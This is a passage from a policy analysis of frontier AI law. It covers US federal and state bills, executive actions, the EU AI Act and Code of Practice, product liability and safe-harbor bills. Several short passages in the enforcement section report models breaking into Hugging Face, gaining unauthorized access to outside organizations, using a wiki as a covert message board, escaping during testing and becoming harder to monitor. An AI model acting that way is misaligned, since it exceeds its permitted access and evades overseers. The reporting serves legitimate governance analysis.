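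The FRONTIER bill's rules are stronger than the state laws in several ways. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It also allows penalties to accumulate daily. It is weaker on misleading statements because it bans only knowing falsehoods in transparency reports, while SB 53 also covers careless falsehoods and statements outside those reports. State attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules, and states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. But if the federal office were understaffed or unwilling to act, a state could not make up for it with its own audits.

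The clause might not stop a state from reviving New York's release ban, because a ban on unreasonably risky models is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But the bill would prevent a state from requiring an outside body's approval before a release.

### Voluntary access, compulsory withdrawal

The federal government has meanwhile intervened more directly than any of these laws do. In his June 2 order on voluntary early access, President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills and to set the threshold above which the order covers a model, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains.

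Trump's AI executive order specifies that nothing in it shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI." An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory licensing or preclearance system without authority from Congress.

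The Commerce Department's June 12 order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users and had begun restoring access by July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact, and suggested that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic.

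A feud became a less complete explanation after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that the new policy applied to the whole industry. OpenAI accepted the limits on its release but did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default," according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

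Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)).

Officials discussed a finished version of the voluntary framework with AI companies in early August but did not publish it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. Industry executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns later. The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because no later order can undo their release.

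Conner argued in Lawfare in October that this amounted to a licensing system in practice. Because the framework was still secret, outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

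The argument describes the incentives persuasively. After what happened to Anthropic, a developer would be reckless to release a powerful closed model against the government's wishes. But the order gives developers the legal right to refuse, and Commerce's action against Anthropic was closer to a product recall than to a license, because the models were already on sale. The delay of GPT-5.6 is a better example of pre-release approval. Even in that case, the government had published no standard for OpenAI to meet, and a company that depends on official goodwill has good reason not to challenge a request in court.

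The FRONTIER bill would put some limits on this kind of intervention. The Secretary of Commerce would have to give written reasons for suspending a model. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June action only if the government cited such a risk. Commerce could still use export controls against a model by arguing that foreigners should not have access to American technology.

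## The EU AI Act: providers assess systemic risk themselves and report to the AI Office

The European Union's duties for frontier models took effect on August 2, 2025, five months before SB 53, and require more of developers than the state laws do. A developer, which the AI Act calls a provider, must assess and reduce its model's systemic risks. A provider that has signed the EU's Code of Practice has also promised to release the model only after concluding that those risks are acceptable, a safety determination that SB 53 does not require. The provider makes this determination alone and sends its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office does not approve releases, but since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, have it taken off the market and fine the provider.

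### The 10^25 threshold and the two-week notice

A general-purpose model falls under the strictest rules if it has "high impact capabilities." *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law, so it can keep the figure more current than one fixed in a state statute.

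The Act's idea of systemic risk is broader than the American idea of catastrophic risk. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. Beacon, at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, is at 15 times the threshold. The provider knows this when it commits to the training run, so its notice is due months before release.

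Beacon may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. This resembles the exemption in the early drafts of SB 1047, except that the Commission decides whether the argument succeeds. If the Commission rejects it, the model keeps its classification. If the Commission designated a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

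### Open-source models

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements. According to Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the exemption applies only to points (a) and (b) of that article, which require technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies building on the model. Publishing a model's weights and architecture makes part of that documentation redundant, but it doesn't reduce the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

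Even this limited exemption excludes models with systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) pointed out. The risk duties are in Article 55, which has no open-source exception. The Commission also counts offering a model for download as placing it on the market, just like offering it through an API or a cloud service. Beacon must therefore carry out the same risk assessment whether it hosts its model or publishes the weights.

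### From the Framework to the risk analysis

Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and tampering. The article does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and it does not expressly forbid releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high.

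Those details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, a provider first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the EU's counterpart to the frontier AI framework in the state laws. In it, the provider explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable and what safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable. The provider also has to estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far.

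Beacon must finalize its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days after Beacon finalizes it. The Office should therefore know Beacon's decision rules about a week before Beacon can release the model, though it may not yet know the decision.

Beacon then compiles a list of risks from the types of harm in the Code's appendix, taking account of past incidents and warnings from the AI Office. It must also consider four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess the same four in its Frontier Governance Framework, the subject of the Midas Project's second complaint. For each risk on its list, Beacon writes scenarios of how the harm might occur.

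Beacon then analyzes the risks by gathering outside information, testing the model, and working out how a capability could lead to harm. For the biological risk, it might review the scientific literature, measure how well the model helps laboratory workers correct mistakes, and consider which other obstacles a terrorist would still face. It also estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code accepts a qualitative estimate, so Beacon can write "low" without giving a probability. The analysis continues after release because Beacon has to monitor how people use the model.

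Unlike SB 53, the Code generally requires Beacon to use independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff for the tests. It makes exceptions for a model as safe as one already assessed and for a provider that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

### Tiers, safety margin and decision

The provider must set criteria for acceptable risk before deciding whether a risk meets them. For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. The provider must justify the tiers and explain how it uses them. It must also add a safety margin to allow for tests that missed something, abilities that emerge later and safeguards that users might defeat.

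If each risk and the overall risk are acceptable under these criteria, the provider may go ahead. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls this a "go/no-go" decision. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk but must set it in advance.

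Suppose Beacon tests how well its model solves laboratory problems involving dangerous viruses, and the model scores 48%. In Beacon's Framework, a score of 40% puts a model in Tier 2, where Beacon will release it with filters that block dangerous questions. A score of 60% puts it in Tier 3, where Beacon will not release it at all.

Users of Beacon's previous model found ways of prompting it that raised its score by 8 points. Beacon adds the same 8 points as a safety margin, gets 56% and releases the model. If it had added 15 points, in case users find better methods this time, the result would have been 63% and Beacon would not have released the model. Either margin is defensible. Beacon also chose the test and the 60% limit, and a competitor using the same test might have set its limit at 50%.

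The provider has the most freedom in choosing the tier thresholds. An outsider with access to the model can check whether it scores 48%, but no test can settle whether Tier 3 should start at 60%, because that depends partly on how much danger Beacon is willing to impose on other people in return for the model's benefits.

The Code limits this freedom somewhat. A provider must use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. It must also review its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate. The review assesses both whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Illinois's audit does not assess adequacy, but an independent auditor conducts it, while in the EU the company reviews itself.

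### When the report is due

The provider puts its conclusion in a Safety and Security Model Report. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The provider must submit the report by the time it places the model on the market. The law firm BCLP also says the AI Office receives the report before release. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report, which must include the reasons for going ahead.

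The provider can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to respond to its report. Beacon can send its report at nine in the morning and release the model at ten. If the AI Office reads the report a week later and finds the safety margin too small, it has to persuade Beacon to change course or use its enforcement powers while people are already using the model.

This timing is still better than in the spring drafts of SB 1047, under which the state might have received the developer's reasons a month after release. The EU report is also fuller than California's transparency report, because it goes to a regulator in confidence and providers may redact it only where national security law requires. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A group like the Midas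 Project would find it hard to compare a company's promises with its results, because only the AI Office holds the documents.

Providers must also update the report when they have reason to believe that their justification no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models. A model can therefore lose its favorable determination after release, and the provider must then add safeguards or withdraw the model.

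### Should a number define acceptable risk?

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) consider this a basic defect of AI regulation in general. They point to aviation, where a function as critical as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion (10^-9) chance of failing per hour of operation. They want a public authority, rather than the company that profits from the release, to decide what probability of failure is acceptable for an AI system. Engineers would then test whether the system meets that limit.

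This criticism of the Code is strong because two providers could estimate the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, disagree about whether it is acceptable, and both comply if they gave good enough reasons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) makes a related argument for explicit tiers, which force people "to decide how much risk they will accept." The Code adopts tiers but leaves that decision to the provider.

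The case for leaving the number open is that nobody could verify it for the worst risks. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* clean trials can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 billion to show that it meets the aviation standard.

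The trials would also have to resemble real use, which is feasible for an automatic braking system, the example Levy and Perl use. But a person who wants a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until something works, and random sampling does little to measure that risk. Their method expressly excludes malicious attacks. They also cite research in which small changes in wording switched leading language models between refusing and complying in 5% to 20% of cases, which is a reason to distrust test scores whether or not the law specifies a number.

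A fixed number might also encourage providers to produce whatever estimate meets it. The Code's drafters described the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and wanted providers to keep improving on the state of the art. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that current data cannot fully measure.

These are good reasons against a single legal limit on the probability of catastrophe, but they don't explain why each company should choose its own tiers. The AI Office receives every signatory's Framework, so it could publish minimum tiers for the four named risks, such as a level of help with pathogens at which no model may be sold without specified safeguards. It could do this without setting a probability, but it would have to defend a judgment that it now leaves to providers.

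### Signing the Code, or not

A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. This makes its position more predictable, though under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine under Article 101. The Code is voluntary, so breaking it does not automatically break the law. The Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act, but it would have the provider's own commitments as evidence.

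The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. By the summer of 2026, "most of the relevant providers" had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

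A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. Until a harmonized European standard exists, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance," which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

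A company that does not sign the Code gains some freedom. Article 55 does not require it to set tiers or add a safety margin, and it can argue that another method controls the risk equally well. But the Commission will probably judge the company's method against the Code, and the company will have to explain every difference.

### The Commission's powers

The duties applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Those powers cover four kinds of action.

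| Provision | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or its scientific panel has made a justified request |
| Article 92 | Test a model, with access through an API or to source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
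| Article 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Beacon's turnover is €600 million, its maximum fine is €18 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

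The Commission can fine a provider for neglecting its risk assessment or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, even if no one has been harmed. Lying to the regulator can lead to as large a fine as failing to make the model safe. A careful provider that makes an honest mistake isn't fined, because a fine requires intent or negligence. The Commission could still have the model withdrawn, since the European Commission's *Article 93* does not require fault.

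That article lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation duties and the rules on representatives of foreign providers, but it oddly omits Article 55. The Commission can request better safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern," but the clause on restricting or recalling a model contains no such requirement. Read literally, the Act makes it easier to order a recall than to order better safeguards, although a court would probably expect the Commission to try the milder measure first.

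The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue," in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. *Article 92* also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf. If the Commission learned of a serious problem from the notification or the Framework, it could probably use these powers before a release. In that case they would resemble pre-release approval, except that the release could go ahead unless the Commission intervened.

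### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, who represents providers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the AI Office. Some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

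OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On September 7, the Commission confirmed that it had received the report but would not say when. The date matters because the Act requires reporting without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

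In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews reported that the requests went to OpenAI, over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relayed the Euronews report, the AI Office had judged the documents that both companies provided voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

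Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which favors OpenAI in the case of its unreleased model. But Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development," and that word would mean little if the Act exempted everything before release. The Commission's argument is easier for a model already on sale in the EU, because the provider's duties for it continue during further tests.

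By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these rules, so providers had not yet seen it penalize a poor risk assessment. The Commission describes informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a step for when talks fail. Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement, especially when the facts are in dispute.

In an open letter to EU leaders, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell demanded the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. Officials can also hear about problems through new channels for complaints from the public, companies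 that build on a model, and whistleblowers, which 高 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

In 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to its powers to evaluate models, restrict them or fine their providers under Articles 92, 93 and 101.

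### Liability for defective software

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, so anyone hurt by a model has to sue under other laws. The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into their national laws, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

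The directive also eases the claimant's burden of proof. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, which might include its Model Report. The court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

- The developer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
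- An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

If a case is so technically complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty, the claimant need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions.

The second presumption could connect the directive to the AI Act. If a court regarded Article 55 as a mandatory product safety requirement, the presumption would apply against a provider that had skipped its risk assessment. No court has decided whether Article 55 is such a requirement. Breaking the Code alone would probably not trigger the presumption, since the Code is voluntary.

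In the opening example, a criminal shut down a hospital's systems with a model's help. The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured during the shutdown could sue. The criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed to the injury, but the patient would have to persuade the court that weak safeguards were a defect.

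The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the model. This defense could matter a great deal for AI because tests often miss what a model can do. But it is harder to use than a plea of reasonable care, because the standard is what science could have revealed, rather than what Beacon or its competitors usually check. Countries may also exclude the defense for some products.

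The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services might not be. Some open-weight licenses also restrict use so much that the model may not count as free and open-source software. If a business builds a noncommercial model into its own product, the business, not the model's author, is liable for defects in the model. The AI Act's risk duties have no such exemption for noncommercial open models.

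The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital cannot use the directive that passed, so it has to rely on its own country's negligence law. Hospitals in France and Poland hit by the same attack could face different burdens of proof against the same developer.

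## Safe harbors: protection from suit in return for reports or audits

The EU's revised product liability rules make it easier to sue AI developers, whereas several American bills would have given developers a safe harbor from some or all liability if they published safety documents or passed an outside audit. Under these bills, developers would still have decided for themselves whether to release a model, but they would have faced less liability if it caused harm.

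None of these bills has become law with generous protection from suit. An Illinois bill stalled in committee, California legislators removed most of the protection from another, and a federal bill has not advanced since 2025.

### Four kinds of protection

Immunity ends a lawsuit without anyone deciding whether the developer was careful. If the developer has met the statute's conditions, the judge dismisses the claim, sometimes before the injured person has seen any of the developer's internal documents. Immunity usually has exceptions for the worst conduct, such as intentional or reckless harm. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so it is much harder to prove than carelessness.

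An affirmative defense can also defeat a claim completely, even if the developer was careless. But the developer has to raise the defense and prove the facts behind it, for example that an approved body had certified the model. The claimant can then contest those facts, perhaps by arguing that the certificate covered an older version. In practice, courts often treat conditional immunity in much the same way.

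Under a rebuttable presumption of care, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care, but the claimant can present evidence that it didn't. How much this helps the developer depends on what the claimant must do to overcome the presumption. Some presumptions disappear as soon as the claimant offers credible evidence to the contrary. These change little in a negligence case, because the claimant already has to prove carelessness.

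The weakest protection treats an audit or a published report only as evidence that the developer took care. The jury weighs it with the other evidence and can still find the developer careless. Courts generally allow such evidence even without a statute, just as they let a company show that it followed industry custom.

### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for publishing a plan

In February 2026, Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report.

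The bill defined critical harms almost as New York's original release ban did, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The definition excluded cyberattacks that a person directed, so the developer would have stayed liable for those under ordinary law. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power, so it would have covered Beacon, the hypothetical developer whose model cost $120 million.

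The protocol was the same kind of document as a frontier AI framework. It needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including the developer's tests, its danger thresholds and examples of what it might do if a model reached them. The developer could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. No official would have reviewed the protocol, and the bill set no minimum level of safety. The developer also had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but could apparently stop afterward.

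A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it expected the model's abilities and risks not to differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also qualify by writing a similar protocol and either accepting the safety requirements under the EU's Code of Practice or letting a federal agency test its models, or by complying with another state's "substantially similar" law. By the time Cunningham filed the bill, SB 53 already required large developers to publish nearly the same documents in California, and most of the leading American companies had signed at least the safety chapter of the EU Code, so they would have received immunity in Illinois for documents they already had to produce elsewhere.

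The bill's threshold was also strange, because protection began only when the harm became catastrophic, which is the kind of harm every other law on frontier models is mainly meant to prevent. If Beacon's carelessness led to 99 deaths, the families could sue for negligence as usual, but if it led to 100, they would have to prove recklessness.

### OpenAI for, Anthropic against

OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that the country needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and that state laws could help if they led toward a federal system, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication. A company spokesperson said the bill focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

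These are reasons to make the rules uniform and limit them to the largest dangers, but not to free a developer that meets them from liability for negligence. California had adopted the same kind of disclosure in 2025 without offering immunity in return.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Fortune). "All" was an exaggeration, since reckless developers would still have been liable. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which combined published safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children.

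Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune that the bill was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, so his opposition was predictable, but he described the bill's terms accurately.

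Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the fault standard in SB 3444. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intended harm involving an AI system. She compared the standard with strict liability, under which a company that does something highly dangerous, such as running a nuclear plant, usually has to pay for the harm whatever its state of mind. It is not settled whether courts would apply strict liability to the release of an AI model, but the bill would have been lenient even compared with ordinary negligence, the rule for driving a car.

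The exception for recklessness could also have left developers better off not looking closely for dangers. A developer that confirmed a danger and released the model anyway might well be reckless, while one that never looked closely would probably be only negligent, and therefore immune. The required protocol would have limited this problem somewhat because it had to describe tests, but the developer chose how thorough those tests were.

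The bill never came close to passing. In April, Cunningham wrote that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief," according to PPC Land. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the bill's official record, lists four successive committee deadlines and no committee vote. On May 22, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee. By the end of May, legislators had passed SB 315, the law with annual audits, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

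### California's SB 813: certification as a defense

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of his bill SB 813 with a plan for private certification of AI. The attorney general would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) to certify models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. Under what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield," anyone sued for injury or property damage would have an affirmative defense if the AI had a valid certificate at the time of the injury.

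The certificate was voluntary, so developers could have released their models without one. Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance rewards certification in a similar way.

Fathom, an organization that hoped to become one of the certifiers, sponsored the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). They argued that AI changes too fast for a traditional agency to regulate, and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly while still answering to the attorney general. They also argued that the promise of legal protection would encourage companies to meet the standards.

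The defense excluded only intentional misconduct, so a certificate would have protected even a reckless company. SB 3444 would not have protected such a company. The defense also covered businesses that used a certified product but had not developed it. The Judiciary Committee imagined a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The only consequence in the bill was that the certifier might lose its designation.

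The committee called this "near total immunity" and expected it to weaken safety. A developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and a business using the model would be better off not knowing about them. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. The attorney general could reject a certifier's plan but not change it, and the certifiers would audit their own independence.

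Trial lawyers also objected. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already take certification into account. The group said a company that followed a certifier's good standards could argue that it had met its duty of care, but an injured person should not lose a case because the standards were poor.

Industry groups whose members might have benefited from the bill's protection also opposed it. TechNet, a trade association, wanted the state to rely on established standards bodies and complained that the new certifiers would underrepresent companies. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" too vague and thought the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers.

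### How the defense became a piece of evidence

To satisfy the Judiciary Committee, McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, available only to developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version in which a claimant could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That would have been easy to do, since an expert's testimony that the developer had skipped an obvious precaution might have been enough.

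By January 2026, McNerney had also dropped the presumption and rebuilt the bill around a state commission and independent verification organizations (IVOs), as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) explains. Fathom remained the sponsor. The bill now mainly served to decide who was qualified to audit AI, which California had not yet settled. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier bills, including SB 53, from which legislators had removed audit requirements. The committee thought the main obstacle to such requirements was the lack of any framework for auditors' competence and independence, which industry groups had also complained about.

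That committee added the clause on lawsuits in July 2026. Legislators later removed the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. Newsom signed the amended bill on September 9. According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

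This is very close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do. It also resembles SB 1047, which made safety protocols "relevant but not conclusive" on reasonable care. The new clause refers to an audit without requiring a passing result, so a claimant could presumably use a bad audit against the developer. The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable. An IVO may charge the developer a market rate, but the fee may not depend on its findings.

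McNerney's office called the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. BSA, a software industry group, had opposed the bill in August as premature and doubted that it would ensure the verifiers were competent. That doubt is reasonable because the statute gives the agency until 2028 to write the criteria, though Newsom's later executive order set an earlier deadline.

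### The RISE Act: disclosure in return for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from suit over errors in AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use to serve clients. A patient harmed by an AI system's bad dosage advice could sue the doctor who relied on it, but not the developer.

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require a developer seeking protection from suit to publish and maintain two documents before deployment. A model card would describe the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards. A model specification would contain the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the hidden text it receives before a user's first question and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training.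 The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known weaknesses.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. It would lose the immunity if it missed the deadline and the omission caused an injury.

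In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denied that the bill granted blanket immunity and argued that unclear liability rules were discouraging investment in professional tools. The bill requires far more than SB 3444 did. It also leaves an injured client someone to sue, often a professional with insurance, whereas victims of a mass attack under SB 3444 would usually have been able to sue only the attacker.

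The bill's weakness is that the professional may not be able to prevent the error. A doctor can read that a model sometimes misses drug interactions and still not know which of its answers are wrong. The developer might be able to fix the problem for every doctor at once, but the bill would excuse the developer for failing to do so, even if a reasonable developer could have foreseen the harm.

AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a page that tracks the bill, lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction. Even if passed, the bill would do little about catastrophic misuse by terrorists, because it covers the use of AI by professionals serving clients.

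### OpenAI's blueprint and "no blanket safe harbors"

On June 2, 2026, less than two months after its support for SB 3444 became news, OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company rejected "blanket safe harbors" and wrote that developers should still have to answer for severe harms. It wanted federal officials to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. If the officials missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

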